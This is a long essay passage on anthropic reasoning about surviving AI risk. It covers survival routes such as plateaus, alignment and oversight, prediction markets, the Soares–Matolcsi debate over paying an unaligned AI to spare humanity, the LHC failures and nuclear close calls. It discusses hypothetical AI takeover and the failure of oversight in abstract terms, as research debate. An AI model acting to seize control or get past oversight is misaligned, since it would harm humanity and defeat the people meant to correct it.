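In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky imagines surviving worlds and draws a bleaker conclusion. Those worlds, he writes, had a written plan decades before this point. Half the people who would have gone into string theory worked on alignment instead, and researchers took responsibility for finding the flaws in their own proposals. He can immediately find holes in any plan we have, so he thinks our world doesn't look like one that survives. He adds that many of the better-prepared worlds will die too.

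Even if preparation helps greatly, most survivors could come from badly prepared worlds, because there are many more of them. Suppose 1 percent of worlds are well prepared and survive 30 percent of the time, while the other 99 percent are badly prepared and survive 1 percent of the time. Then 0.3 percent of all worlds are well prepared and survive, and 0.99 percent are badly prepared and survive, so about 77 percent of survivors come from badly prepared worlds.

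That wouldn't improve our chances. If we live in an unprepared world, our chance of surviving in this example is 1 percent, no matter how many survivors also started unprepared. Yudkowsky's pessimism depends on how often worlds like ours survive, and we can't infer that from a description of the typical survivor.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave a more hopeful estimate in *success without dignity* (2023). He thought humanity had a better than 10 percent chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. He wrote that most successful human projects look like "dumpster fires" from close up. His examples include the eradication of smallpox and the absence of nuclear explosions since 1945 except in tests. He expected the response to AI to be similar, with fallible safety measures and reckless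 people even inside the best labs, but thought it could still succeed.

Karnofsky's route to survival begins with AI systems of roughly human ability, which he thought might be easy to align. Companies could attack their own systems to find faults before release, or have AI "watchdogs" argue that other systems are dangerous. If this worked even moderately well, safe systems could outnumber dangerous ones and do much of the later research. They might find a cheap method of alignment that scales, or demonstrate the danger in a way that persuades governments to act.

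Some of his optimism came from how developers trained models at the time. They trained them mostly to predict text and only slightly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for behavior that people approve of or that passes tests. He guessed that this balance would become less favorable, and labs have since relied much more on reinforcement learning. He still didn't want his readers to relax. He argued that extra effort is worth more when things could go many different ways than when humanity is nearly certain to die or nearly certain to live.

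### How much each route weighs

The relative-weight argument is sound, but it doesn't provide the weights. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, divide survival over the next few thousand years into four main routes, each of which asks something different of us:

| Route | How humanity survives | What it asks of people |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful | Very little |
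| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research that would make AI that powerful | Use accidents to win support for a ban |
| Alignment | Powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying us | Create conditions in which AI is content to coexist with us |
| Oversight | We reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Prevent accidents and monitor AI closely |

They treat the routes as layers of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. Humanity dies only if all four fail. Suppose each layer has a 50 percent chance of working once the earlier ones have failed. The chance of doom is then 1 in 16. Of the survivors, 53 percent owe their survival to a technical plateau and 7 percent to oversight. The plateau gets the most credit because it comes first, and it also requires the least work, so most survivors can have done nothing special even when all the layers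 are equally reliable.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that a technical plateau will save us, given the talent and money going into AI and the chance that AI will speed up its own development. They also consider "incredible good luck", in which powerful AI systems go wrong every time they try to destroy us. They think this becomes less likely over long periods because the luck has to keep recurring. Even if humanity had a 90 percent chance of surviving each attempt by luck, it would survive 50 attempts only about one time in 200.

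The same arithmetic suggests that some kinds of effort are unlikely to keep a world safe for long. Cappelen and colleagues argue that oversight depends on fallible people and equipment, so small risks add up. A 0.1 percent risk each year leaves a 37 percent chance of surviving for 1,000 years and a 5 percent chance of surviving for 3,000. They also expect periods in which new abilities outpace the existing safeguards. Over thousands of years, the survivors should mostly come from worlds that found something more permanent than constant vigilance, such as a solution to alignment that carries over to each new generation of AI.

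Researchers disagree about how likely that is. Cappelen and colleagues argue that AI systems will compete with us for resources and control, and that current alignment methods don't inspire confidence. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, replies that a conflict of goals doesn't imply destruction. Nation-states also pursue long-term goals and favor some people over others, but we wouldn't conclude that they will destroy humanity without hearing how they might do it. Many goals may give an AI some reason to seek power, just as a father needs some power to look after his children. But the argument for doom needs the much stronger claim that seeking power is usually an AI's best option even if doing so destroys humanity.

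Svarc also points out that Cappelen and colleagues cite a list of failures against a common alignment method, but about half of those failures occurred before the method existed. These are fair criticisms of the case against alignment, though they don't show that alignment is likely. If Svarc is right, more of the surviving weight belongs to the alignment route. But some of that weight would go to worlds where AI was never inclined to destroy anyone, and alignment researchers would have contributed little to survival there.

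A prediction market offers one rough estimate of the weights. Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome* asks people to bet play money on the reason for a good outcome, if there is one. An outcome counts as okay if it achieves at least a fifth of the value that was possible and the people alive at the time don't die or suffer some other awful fate. In a copy of the market from March 2026, the leading answers and some of the more dramatic ones stood as follows:

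| Reason for an okay outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Something simple just works, such as training AI on human data and then rewarding it for being kind | 17% |
| Alignment is easier than Yudkowsky predicts, and the leading group's effort is enough | 15% |
| Getting AI to do the alignment research just works | 13% |
| The world holds off powerful AI until people can enhance themselves or find another way past the danger | 7% |
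| A tremendous effort and a long delay solve alignment first | 5% |
| An AI with strange motives happens to produce a good universe | 3% |

On these figures, the typical happy survivor did some work on a problem that turned out to be manageable. Heroic effort and pure luck are both much less likely. The market's description warns that people tend to give an outcome more probability when someone splits it into many options, so the list shouldn't make anyone think an okay outcome is likely overall.

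The figures also depend on making people choose a single reason. In April 2026, a companion market, Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) has an okay outcome*, let traders bet on labels that can apply together. "Huge alignment effort" stood at 49 percent and "alignment relatively easy" at 41 percent. All the labels added up to 410 percent, so traders evidently expect several things to have gone right at once.

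### When luck outweighs effort

If effort almost never succeeds, the relative-weight argument favors coincidence and no longer shows that most survivors got there by effort. In the worked example, effort and coincidence save equal numbers of people in hard worlds when effort succeeds in 0.5 percent of them. If effort succeeded in only 0.01 percent, coincidence would save 50 times as many people in those worlds as effort would. Giving up would then lower humanity's chance of survival by less than 1 in 10,000, but with 8 billion people alive, that would still mean about 700,000 more deaths on average.

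Coincidence may also be more common than the cosmic-ray example suggests, because it can take the form of ordinary events like wars and recessions. The commenter who imagined the cosmic rays suggested that most surviving branches might have had a war over Cuba in 1963 that set their economies back to steam and horses, while ours narrowly survived because of two recessions. In the earlier example of a war over Taiwan, branches with a war made up 71 percent of the survivors.

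But a war that delays AI doesn't align it. Unless civilization never recovers, somebody still has to use the extra time to align it, so many of these survivors would owe their lives to both coincidence and effort. The same is true of Yudkowsky's hope for a lucky break that prepared people can exploit. Suppose a lucky break comes in 10 percent of hard worlds and nobody survives without one. Prepared people turn the break into survival half the time, and unprepared people do so one time in 20. Preparation then raises the survival rate in hard worlds from 0.5 to 5 percent. Every survivor was lucky, but nine out of ten of the prepared survivors would have died if nobody had prepared.

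Some of the luck may lie in which technology came first, as the writer on LessWrong suggested. Suppose a quarter of branches develop a kind of AI that people can align 20 percent of the time, and the rest develop a kind that they can align 1 percent of the time. Of the branches where effort succeeds, 87 percent will have the easier technology. Their researchers may take all the credit, unaware that the same work would usually have failed with the harder technology. For people who already have the easier kind, though, all their future branches share that luck, and they have a 20 percent chance of success if they do the work.

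Relative weights also affect what kind of survival to expect. In another online discussion, one person argued that a failed attempt at alignment would almost always kill everyone, so people who survive will mostly have succeeded. Another thought full success extremely unlikely, and considered it quite possible that AI would keep people alive but deprive them of something that makes life worth living. Suppose 1 percent of failures leave people alive. If alignment has a 10 percent chance of succeeding, 92 percent of survivors will have an aligned AI. If it has a 0.5 percent chance, only a third will, and the rest will live under an AI that was not fully aligned but left them alive.

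## How much of the outcome is already settled in every branch

The claim that most survivors survived through effort assumes that similar efforts succeed in some branches and fail in others. That assumption may be wrong. A 10 percent chance of survival could mean that luck differs between branches and a tenth of them, measured by weight, survive. It could also mean that the outcome is already settled and is the same in nearly every branch, with a 10 percent chance that this outcome is survival.

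There are also mixtures of the two. In each row below, alignment has a 10 percent chance of being easy, but the rows differ in how much the outcome depends on whether it is easy or hard.

| How much is settled | Weight that survives if alignment is easy | Weight that survives if it is hard | Overall chance of survival | Lost weight per unit of surviving weight, if it is hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
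| Nothing | 10% | 10% | 10% | 9 |
| Part of it | 55% | 5% | 10% | 19 |
| Nearly everything | About 100% | 1 in 2^75 | 10% | About 4 × 10^22 |

The odds of survival are the same in both rows, but the difference between the rows matters to anyone who takes comfort in the surviving branches. In the top row, a tenth of the weight is certain to survive. In the bottom row, some branch always survives, but there is a 90 percent chance that the surviving branches have almost no weight.

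Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the bottom row is closer to the truth. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi 2024) quotes comments in which he argues that a 20 percent chance of success doesn't imply that 20 percent of branches succeed. He guesses that the result is "grossly overdetermined" and that we don't know which way. He has compared this to the speed of light, where there may be a better than one in a billion chance that something can break the limit, but nobody concludes that one photon in every billion does.

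Other factors besides the difficulty of alignment could also be settled. Soares mentions how open the public is to argument and how sensibly governments would respond if opinion shifted. Unlike a digit of π, these vary between branches, but perhaps not by enough to change the result.

### Whether small differences add up

Others expect the future to vary much more between branches. In a discussion of many-worlds and Yudkowsky's "die with dignity" essay, one forum user conceded that a single quantum event probably can't save anyone who is otherwise going to die. But this user expected tiny differences to grow exponentially before powerful AI arrives, so that in some branches the first alignment method anyone discovered would happen to be the right one.

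There are physical reasons to expect branches to diverge somewhat. A commenter on *Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention*, a forum post about using quantum randomness to make branches differ, noted that the random jostling of molecules affects which genes each egg or sperm cell receives, so branches that divide today will soon contain different babies. The commenter expected societies to diverge substantially within a few hundred years at most, and guessed that similar noise in the brain could change people's behavior noticeably within weeks.

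However, histories that differ in their details can still have the same outcome. The post compares preventing extinction to preventing the industrial revolution. Small changes could in principle have prevented the industrial revolution, but a world in which they did would be strange. Most histories might likewise lead to unaligned AI unless something pushes hard against it. If many companies are racing to build the same kind of system, replacing one researcher with a sibling might change only when it gets built.

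Another person in the "dignity" discussion thought it overwhelmingly likely that some branch survives, but used an example to show how rare such branches could be. Suppose a computer calculation fails only if cosmic rays flip 200 particular components, each with a chance of 1 in 10^12. The chance of failure is 1 in 10^2400. At 10^22 operations a second, the expected wait for one failure is about 10^2370 years, yet branches with a failure exist now. The commenter left open whether surviving AI depends on something as ordinary as a change in the weather or as improbable as this failure.

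### A rescue that survivors would pay for

The weight of the surviving branches would matter a great deal if the survivors could help everyone else, as Matolcsi proposed. If humanity solves alignment in some branches and comes to control a large part of the universe, the survivors could simulate societies that are about to build AI. Whenever an AI took over one of these simulations but let the humans live, the survivors would give it ten planets in the real universe.

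An AI that has really taken over can't tell whether it is in a simulation. By sparing humanity, it loses about one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is simulated, so an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible might leave us alone. Philosophers call this acausal trade, in which two parties who can't communicate each act on a prediction of what the other will do. Matolcsi admits that, despite the post's title, people in luckier branches are compensating the AI, not tricking it.

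The price depends on how much weight those people have. Let s be the weight of the surviving branches and l the weight of the lost ones. If the AI cares about matter in proportion to branch weight, and sparing humanity costs it an amount c, the survivors must pay at least:

payment in each surviving branch = c × l / s

If 10 percent of the weight survives, saving one planet requires giving up nine in exchange, so an offer of ten is enough. Running more simulations doesn't reduce the number of planets required. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, pointed out that the AI could run its own simulations, and argued that humanity's share should depend on its chance of winning. Matolcsi accepted this in theory for an ideally rational AI, but thought the first AI to take over might reason more like a person and be swayed by the number of simulations.

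Soares doubted that the survivors would have enough to offer. If victory required 75 coin tosses to all go our way, the surviving branches would have a total weight of 2^-75, or about 1 in 4 × 10^22. Even by giving up all their matter, he wrote, the survivors would struggle to obtain a single star for the losers. He later explained that he had chosen 75 because it marks this threshold, not as an estimate of anyone's chances. But he guessed that the true weight was far lower for survivors whom the dead would have regarded as themselves.

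Sparing humanity could also cost the AI much more than a star. The fastest way to expand into space might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory, so leaving it habitable could cause a delay. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that each year of delay puts about one five-billionth of the reachable universe permanently out of reach. Competition from expanding aliens might raise the loss to one part in 100 million. Matolcsi thinks survivors would readily spend a ten-millionth of their resources on the rescue. By the formula above, they could then afford it only if their weight was at least the following:

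| What sparing humanity costs the AI | Weight needed if survivors pay everything | Weight needed if they pay a ten-millionth |
|---|---|---|
| One star | 1 in 4 × 10^22 | 1 in 4 × 10^15 |
| A year's delay, without rival aliens | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 500 |
| A year's delay, with rival aliens | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 11 |

So the rescue could fail even if 2^-75 is far too low an estimate. Matolcsi acknowledged this in the thread, saying that a weight of one in a billion would make it hard to compensate for a year's delay.

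### The dispute over 2^-75

Matolcsi found Soares's figure hard to believe because so many events could change the outcome. Someone might use nuclear weapons against Taiwan and halt chip development. The president of El Salvador might hear a good argument for designer babies and legalize experiments that turn out to work. For the surviving weight to be as low as 2^-75, survival through any such event would have to be almost impossible.

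For example, suppose a war that stops chip production has a weight of 1 in 1,000, and the extra time leads to success in one in a million of those branches. That path alone has a weight of one in a billion, almost 40 trillion times 2^-75. Even if success needs 75 coincidences, its weight is 2^-75 only if just one set of coincidences would work. If a trillion different sets would work, and no two could happen together, the total weight would be about 1 in 38 billion.

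Soares replied that he wouldn't be shocked by a ratio of 2^75 between the branches where we die and those where we live. In his view, such a ratio would mean only that we had never been "a few epileptic seizures and a well-placed thunderstorm" away from the other outcome.

They were partly talking about different periods. Soares had written about branches that divide at the "last minute", which Matolcsi took to mean the last 60 seconds. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggested that the phrase could cover a decade or more, since a person might care about any version of themselves who shared their genes or their childhood. Soares said he had left the period vague on purpose. He thought 75 lucky coin tosses would very likely be enough if they could start 50 years ago, because different people would be born, but very likely not enough if they started once people could hear an AI's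 self-replicating factories approaching. He guessed that a doomed Earth would need more than 75 starting from today, but he wasn't sure.

Matolcsi and Greenblatt also thought that Soares's figure conflicted with his choice of career. Matolcsi argued that if decades of quantum accidents, including who gets born, could change the chance of success by only 2^-75, no single person's work could change it by more. In that case, he argued, Soares would do more good by buying malaria bed nets.

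Greenblatt supposed that the chance of an AI takeover would be 1 in 10 billion higher if Soares had never been born. Since his birth depended on a little quantum randomness, such randomness can change the odds by at least that much, which is far more than 2^-75. Starting only ten years ago, perhaps ten lucky coin tosses could have spared Soares an illness and given him one more week of work. Greenblatt estimated that the extra week would reduce the chance of takeover by about 1 in 10 trillion. Multiplied by the 1 in 1,024 chance of ten lucky tosses, that reduction is still more than three million times 2^-75.

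Greenblatt recognized that averaging over settled facts is a weakness of his own argument. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that we live in a world where the outcome is close, and that Soares's work improves the odds there by 1 in 10 million. His work then improves the odds by 1 in 10 billion on average, even if it achieves nothing anywhere else. In a world where alignment is far too hard, the surviving branches could still have a total weight below 2^-75. Soares answered similarly. He said the worlds where his choices matter are the ones that motivate him, and that people in a fully deterministic universe would still have reason to act if they didn't know how things would turn out.

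This removes the inconsistency, but it doesn't make the low figure likely. A doomed world would still have wars, illnesses and changes of government, and over several years these could affect the outcome. So 2^-75 seems too low for branches dividing today, unless catastrophe is very close or no delay could help. The range of possible weights is still huge, and most of it is too low to justify a year's delay.

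### Help from further away

If branches that split from ours recently can't offer enough to save us, branches that split earlier might. Matolcsi asked why we should count only branches that split from today onward, rather than from 200 years ago, when history could still have produced a wiser civilization. Soares replied that survivors from an earlier split would have many more lost populations to save. Matolcsi pointed out that there would also be more survivors, and that only the ratio of survivors to lost populations affects how much each survivor must give up. But going back further doesn't improve that ratio if alignment is too hard for nearly every version of humanity.

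Distant survivors would also have to work out whom to save. Soares had argued that they couldn't distinguish civilizations that really existed and died from the countless plausible ones that never existed, and so would spread their resources too thinly. Matolcsi later persuaded him that this problem doesn't necessarily rule out a rescue. If the simulations are convincing enough, an AI should accept the offer even when the survivors have only a rough idea of which AIs exist. Survivors might also find real aliens about to build a dangerous AI and use them as a sample.

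Soares's concession makes rescue by distant civilizations more plausible, but it doesn't increase the weight of the branches close to ours. It also leaves open whether the survivors would want to give up resources for it. Matolcsi hoped to commit his future self to the scheme, but Wei Dai, another commenter, compared this to a child vowing to spend any future fortune on comic books.

### Splitting the timeline

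If too little varies between branches, people could try to make them vary more. *Splitting the timeline* proposes tying important decisions to quantum measurements, so that different branches follow different policies. The decisions have to be large enough to change the danger. Choosing the color of a house this way would achieve nothing, because an AI that kills everyone in the blue-house branch will do the same in the red-house one. One of the post's examples of an important decision is whether Open Philanthropy should invest in OpenAI.

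Suppose there are two policies, and each has a 50 percent chance of being fatal, with the same result in every branch that adopts it. If every branch adopts the same policy, there is a 50 percent chance that anybody survives. If a quantum coin puts half the branch weight under each policy, and the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one half survives is 75 percent. But the chance that both halves survive is 25 percent, so the expected surviving weight is still 50 percent.

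A commenter under the post gave a more extreme example. Faster AI research might be safe and slower research carry a 98 percent risk of catastrophe, or it might be the other way round, and you think these equally likely. If the risk is a settled fact under each policy, the choices compare as follows:

| | Choose one policy | Use a quantum coin |
|---|---|---|
| Expected weight that survives | 51% | 51% |
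| Chance that at least half the weight survives | 51% | 100% |
| Chance that at least half the weight is lost | 49% | 98% |

The coin guarantees that humanity survives in branches with substantial weight, and makes it almost certain that humanity also dies in others with substantial weight. The post's author compared the appeal of this to wanting at least one member of your family to survive, even if you can't increase the number you expect to save. Someone who cares about branches only in proportion to their weight gains nothing from the coin.

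The benefit also shrinks if both policies depend on the same settled fact. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that alignment is too hard for either policy to succeed, and each policy has a 50 percent chance of survival overall. If the remaining risks are independent, the quantum coin raises the chance that anyone survives from 50 percent to about 58 percent. If all the risks were independent, it would raise that chance to 75 percent.

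The commenter thought there were already so many branches that a deliberate split was astronomically unlikely to make the difference between one surviving branch and none. The author first replied that nearly all these branches might share the same fate, but later added a note to the post expressing less excitement about the idea, citing this objection and the comment about egg and sperm cells. Another person pointed out that if people are seriously considering a split, they probably already choose each option in some fairly ordinary branches. A deliberate split might still give an unpopular policy half the weight instead of a millionth.

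If the policies differ in risk, the split also changes expected survival. With a 60 percent chance of survival under one policy and 40 percent under the other, a quantum coin gives an expected surviving weight of 50 percent. That is better than following the worse policy everywhere, but anyone who knows which policy is safer can get 60 percent by choosing it. If the risks are independent, using the coin instead of choosing the safer policy raises the chance that somebody survives from 60 to 76 percent, but lowers the expected surviving weight from 60 to 50 percent.

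## What observations could tell luck from safety

None of these calculations shows whether the danger is small or we have been lucky. To find out, we would need to observe something that survivors are more likely to see in the first case than in the second. People disagree about whether survival itself counts as evidence at all. One early argument about this concerned a machine that broke down before anyone could use it.

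### A collider that keeps failing

In September 2008 a mechanical failure damaged the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, days after it first started up. Some people feared that its collisions would destroy the world, and many online commenters suggested that we were alive only because it had failed. In *How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many?*, Yudkowsky (2008) thought this was premature. Collisions weren't due for some weeks, so even a deadly collider wouldn't have killed anyone yet. But he asked how many later failures would justify taking the suggestion seriously.

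Suppose the collider starts correctly 90 percent of the time, and the odds that it is deadly begin at 1 to a billion. If you take your survival as given, a deadly collider is certain to fail, because you couldn't have survived a successful start. A safe one has a 10 percent chance of failing. Each failure therefore multiplies the odds of deadliness by 10.

| Failures in a row | Odds that it is deadly, taking survival as given | Odds, counting survival as evidence |
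|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 billion | 1 to 1 billion |
| 5 | 1 to 10,000 | 1 to 1 billion |
| 9 | Even | 1 to 1 billion |
| 10 | 10 to 1 | 1 to 1 billion |

A commenter named Davis did the same calculation with a one in five chance of failure and found that it would take 13 failures to pass even odds.

Another commenter, simon, argued for the right-hand column. The argument starts with 100 worlds that have a deadly collider and 100 that have a safe one. After one attempt, the collider has failed in 10 worlds of each kind. It has killed everyone in the other 90 deadly worlds and is running normally in the other 90 safe ones. Someone who sees a failure is in one of 20 worlds, half of them deadly, so the odds are still even. To get the middle column, you have to give the 10 surviving deadly worlds the weight of all 100.

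One reply made the same point with a prison that starts with 10,000 prisoners. Every morning the guards pick nine-tenths of the remaining prisoners at random and take them away. Some prisoners think the others are being freed, and some think they are being shot. After the fourth morning, only you are left. This tells you nothing about what happened to the others, because you had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the last prisoner on either theory. If they were shot, your still being there may seem unsurprising because nobody else is alive to wonder about it, but that doesn't change the chance that you would be the one left.

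Yudkowsky said he was using SSA without SIA, and added, "I know it's wrong but I don't have any better approach". The middle column follows from SSA if the reference class includes only survivors and the danger is the same everywhere, as a deadly collider's would be. An anthropic shadow over the Cold War follows from SSA under the same two conditions.

In the end the argument was never put to the test. Engineers repaired the collider, and it has been producing collisions since 2009.

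### Something that keeps saving you

If the machine failing a thousand times in a row would convince anyone that survival has to be taken as given, then ten failures should be slight evidence for it. Christopher King would instead conclude from a thousand failures that some real cause kept stopping the machine, such as an incompetent cleaning company or Superman. He calls such a cause an "anthropic angel".

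The commenters on Yudkowsky's post had less exotic candidates. One thought a secret group of saboteurs was more likely than a deadly collider. James Miller, who later devised the π example, pointed to a flaw in the design that would prevent the collider from ever working. If we give all such causes together a prior probability of only 1 in a million, they still win after ten failures:

| Explanation of ten failures | Share, taking survival as given | Share, counting survival as evidence |
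|---|---|---|
| Something always stops the collider | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| It is deadly and failed by chance | 0.1% | 1 in 10 trillion |
| It is safe and failed by chance | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The two methods still disagree about the middle row, but the disagreement hardly matters. More failures won't make a deadly collider as probable as a protecting cause, because even someone who takes survival as given would expect every failure equally under either explanation.

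A protecting cause and luck lead to different predictions about the next attempt. If the first ten failures were luck, the eleventh attempt has a 90 percent chance of working, and a working collider will kill everyone if it is deadly. If something always stops the collider, the eleventh attempt will fail too. King concludes that the more often you have been saved, the more you can rely on being saved again, whereas a believer in the anthropic shadow would become more frightened each time.

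Engineers could find out why the machine keeps failing without making an eleventh attempt. Luck should produce an ordinary mixture of breakdowns, such as a leak one month and a power cut the next, while a design flaw or a saboteur will tend to leave the same traces each time. Engineers could also run the machine at energies too low to be dangerous. If it fails ten times out of ten at those energies too, the machine is faulty.

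King applies the same reasoning to a forgetful man who keeps his favorite fedora through one strange coincidence after another. The man should suspect that something is looking after the hat. He shouldn't expect to lose it soon on the grounds that he could only be wearing it in a world where he still has it.

Yudkowsky ended by asking whether, after the collider had failed 100 times, you would keep it ready and try to fire it only after nuclear terrorism or an economic crash, so that the survivors would find themselves in a world without either. One commenter imagined ten branches, with a terrorist attack in just one. Firing a deadly collider there would kill everyone in that branch and do nothing for the other nine, which were never going to be attacked. Another commenter pointed out that after that many failures, you should expect the collider to fail again anyway.

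### The hero and the Dust

Yudkowsky's story *The Hero With A Thousand Chances* sets the same puzzle in a fantasy world. The people there have fought the Dust for centuries, an enemy that reduces everything to chaos and can't be beaten twice by the same trick. Their ruling council summons heroes from other worlds, and most of them win through absurd good luck. Aerhien, who leads the council, doesn't believe chance could have saved her people so often, and credits a hidden Counter-Force.

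The newest hero asks whether everything in this world is constantly splitting, then tells the council that the Counter-Force won't help them this time or ever again. The council remembers a long run of luck only because the branches without it are gone. He also asks whether a victorious Dust would end the world instantly, and is dismayed to hear that it enslaves people before it kills them. People in the losing branches would therefore live to see their defeat. He sets out to destroy the Dust for good, and begins by consulting the records of every earlier hero.

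King thinks the hero is wrong. In his rewritten version, a hero compares the council to people who see a thousand heads in a row and never check whether the coin has two heads. Who is right depends on how common protected worlds were to begin with, as with Turchin's safe and dangerous planets. If each attack has an even chance of ending an unprotected world, about one in a billion such worlds will survive 30 attacks, so Aerhien can relax a little only if more than about one world in a billion has a real Counter-Force.

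Another reader of the story thought the council's world might be unlucky. In other branches the heroes may have destroyed the Dust completely and stopped summoning anyone, so a new hero would always arrive somewhere still in danger. The worlds that still summon heroes may therefore be a poor guide to how safe most worlds are.

A third reader was reminded of an experiment in which researchers gave each rat a treat exactly 30 seconds after it entered a cage, whatever it did. One rat learned to turn in circles and another to stand on its hind legs, as if that produced the treat. Survivors of a lucky world could come to believe in heroes in the same way. To find out whether heroes help, the council would need to compare attacks with and without a hero, which is hard when a successful attack would end the world.

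### Disasters that never coincide

Stuart Armstrong proposed a more practical test in *Anthropic signature* (2014). If civilization ends only when a large pandemic and a large recession strike together, and the two are otherwise unrelated, survivors will find that small pandemics and small recessions coincide about as often as chance predicts, but that large ones have never coincided. So if two kinds of event are unrelated when small but coincide less often than chance predicts when large, selection may have removed the worst combinations from the survivors' history.

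If each disaster has an even chance of happening in a given period, survivors are equally likely to have had only the pandemic, only the recession, or neither. The correlation between the two is then −0.5, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 would mean that exactly one of them always happens. The correlation is much weaker for rarer disasters, only about −0.01 if survivors find each disaster in 1 percent of periods.

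This makes the signature very hard to detect, as one commenter feared. If large pandemics and large recessions each independently had a 10 percent chance of striking in any year, there would still be a 13 percent chance that they never coincided in 200 years. If each had a 1 percent chance, the chance that they never coincided would be 98 percent. Another commenter worried that if the disasters are common enough for us to notice that they never coincide, and nothing is keeping them apart, they could coincide at any time.

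Even a clear signature wouldn't show that the combination is deadly. Under the 10 percent assumption, the chance of going 200 years without a coincidence is 13 percent whether or not a coincidence would kill us. Only someone who takes survival as given can treat the pattern as evidence of danger. Others should first look for an ordinary link between the events, such as people traveling less during recessions and so spreading fewer diseases.

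One suggested prediction was that accidents with nuclear weapons systems should be rarer when tension between the superpowers is high, because an accident then would be more likely to start a war. The two most famous incidents don't fit this prediction. Vasili Arkhipov refused to approve firing a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and Stanislav Petrov dismissed a false warning of American missiles in 1983, another very tense year. But two cases are weak evidence, and incidents at tense moments are more likely to become famous.

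### What nuclear close calls can show

*We live in the luckiest timeline*, a recent blog post, repeats the claim that surviving the Cold War tells us almost nothing about such risks. Critiques of the anthropic shadow, including *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, have already answered this claim. Close calls are easier to use as evidence than survival, because people are still alive afterward to count them.

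Tegmark argues in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) that the risk of an accidental nuclear war can't be zero, since computer faults, power failures, navigation errors and a crashed bomber have all brought one closer. The size of the risk depends on how close these incidents came to causing a war. In a 2021 conversation quoted in *Nuclear war anthropics*, the podcaster Julia Galef said she would have put the chance of war at perhaps 25 percent in many of them. She then noticed that her estimates, taken together, made the absence of a war very surprising, which led her to doubt them. Toby Ord agreed that this was a reason to doubt them.

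If each of 20 incidents had a 25 percent chance of starting a war, the chance of avoiding war would be 0.3 percent. If each had a 2.5 percent chance, it would be 60 percent. Even someone who began 90 percent sure that the risk was 25 percent per incident should, after seeing no war, favor 2.5 percent by 21 to 1.

The post asks why neither speaker considered selection, which would also make each estimate look reasonable and the total too high. A commenter replied that if either a small miracle or a large one could have saved you, you should expect that it was the small one. Overestimating the risk of each incident is a much smaller miracle than being lucky 20 times.

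Selection also can't explain much when a nuclear war would leave survivors. Suppose 20 incidents each carried a 25 percent risk of nuclear war, and that such a war would kill 95 percent of people. War would then have broken out in 99.7 percent of histories, and about 94 percent of the people alive today across all histories would be living in the aftermath of one. Selection would raise the probability of our peaceful past from 0.3 percent to 6 percent, but that past would still be surprising.

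A long list of close calls can suggest two opposite things. It shows that dangerous situations are common, and also that people usually get out of them. The rule of succession, an old formula for estimating the chance of an event from its record, gives a rough idea of how the two balance. If something has happened k times in n tries, the rule puts the chance that it happens next time at (k + 1)/(n + 2). Applied to 80 years without a nuclear war, it gives:

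| Years with a close call, out of 80 | Chance that next year has one | Chance that it leads to war | Chance of war next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 50% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 7.3% | 14% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 26% | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| 80 | 99% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The figures in the last column depend on the rule's crude starting assumptions, but comparing the rows is useful. Discovering more close calls should worry us somewhat, though much less than it would if we ignored how they ended.

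In *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses*, Turchin takes a ratio from other fields, about 100 close calls for each disaster, and applies it to nuclear war. Twenty nuclear close calls would then imply an 18 percent chance of war by now, and 200 would imply 87 percent. He suspects that there were many close calls we don't know about, and concludes that we live in an improbable world. This conclusion depends on the assumption that nuclear weapons resemble those other fields. The lack of a nuclear war is some evidence that they don't, or that there were fewer close calls than he thinks.

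### The shortages and the war that were supposed to come

The future anthropic shadow at least led to predictions that people can check. In the examples that Miller and Turchin collected, computing power would become scarce, probably because of a war over Taiwan, and this would slow AI down. They also mentioned a recent series of earthquakes as a sign that a natural disaster might do the same.

By December 2026 the record looked different. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reported in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is slower than the roughly sixfold growth of 2023, but 2023 was an exceptional year, following the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch also found some signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically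 significant and might reflect a lull between generations of chips. According to Epoch's records, the computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

No war has cut off the supply of chips from Taiwan. Nvidia has begun shipping its next generation of chips, which it could hardly do if its main manufacturer's factories had been destroyed.

Turchin also suggested that AI might run into diminishing returns. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

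How much this counts against the theory depends on what the theory predicted. In the earlier example, war breaks out in 20 percent of branches, but 71 percent of survivors live in branches where it did. If believers had expected a war by the end of 2026 with 71 percent confidence and everyone else with 20 percent, its absence would cut the odds in favor of the believers' theory by nearly two-thirds. But they set no date, and Karlin's forecast of a setback runs until the early 2030s. Without a deadline, believers can always say that the rescue is still coming. They could even count the slowdown since 2023 as its beginning.

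### Surviving a danger that has not arrived

AI has improved a lot without killing everyone, but this is reassuring only if some system so far could have done so. If none could, we can't infer from our survival that a system with that ability would be safe.

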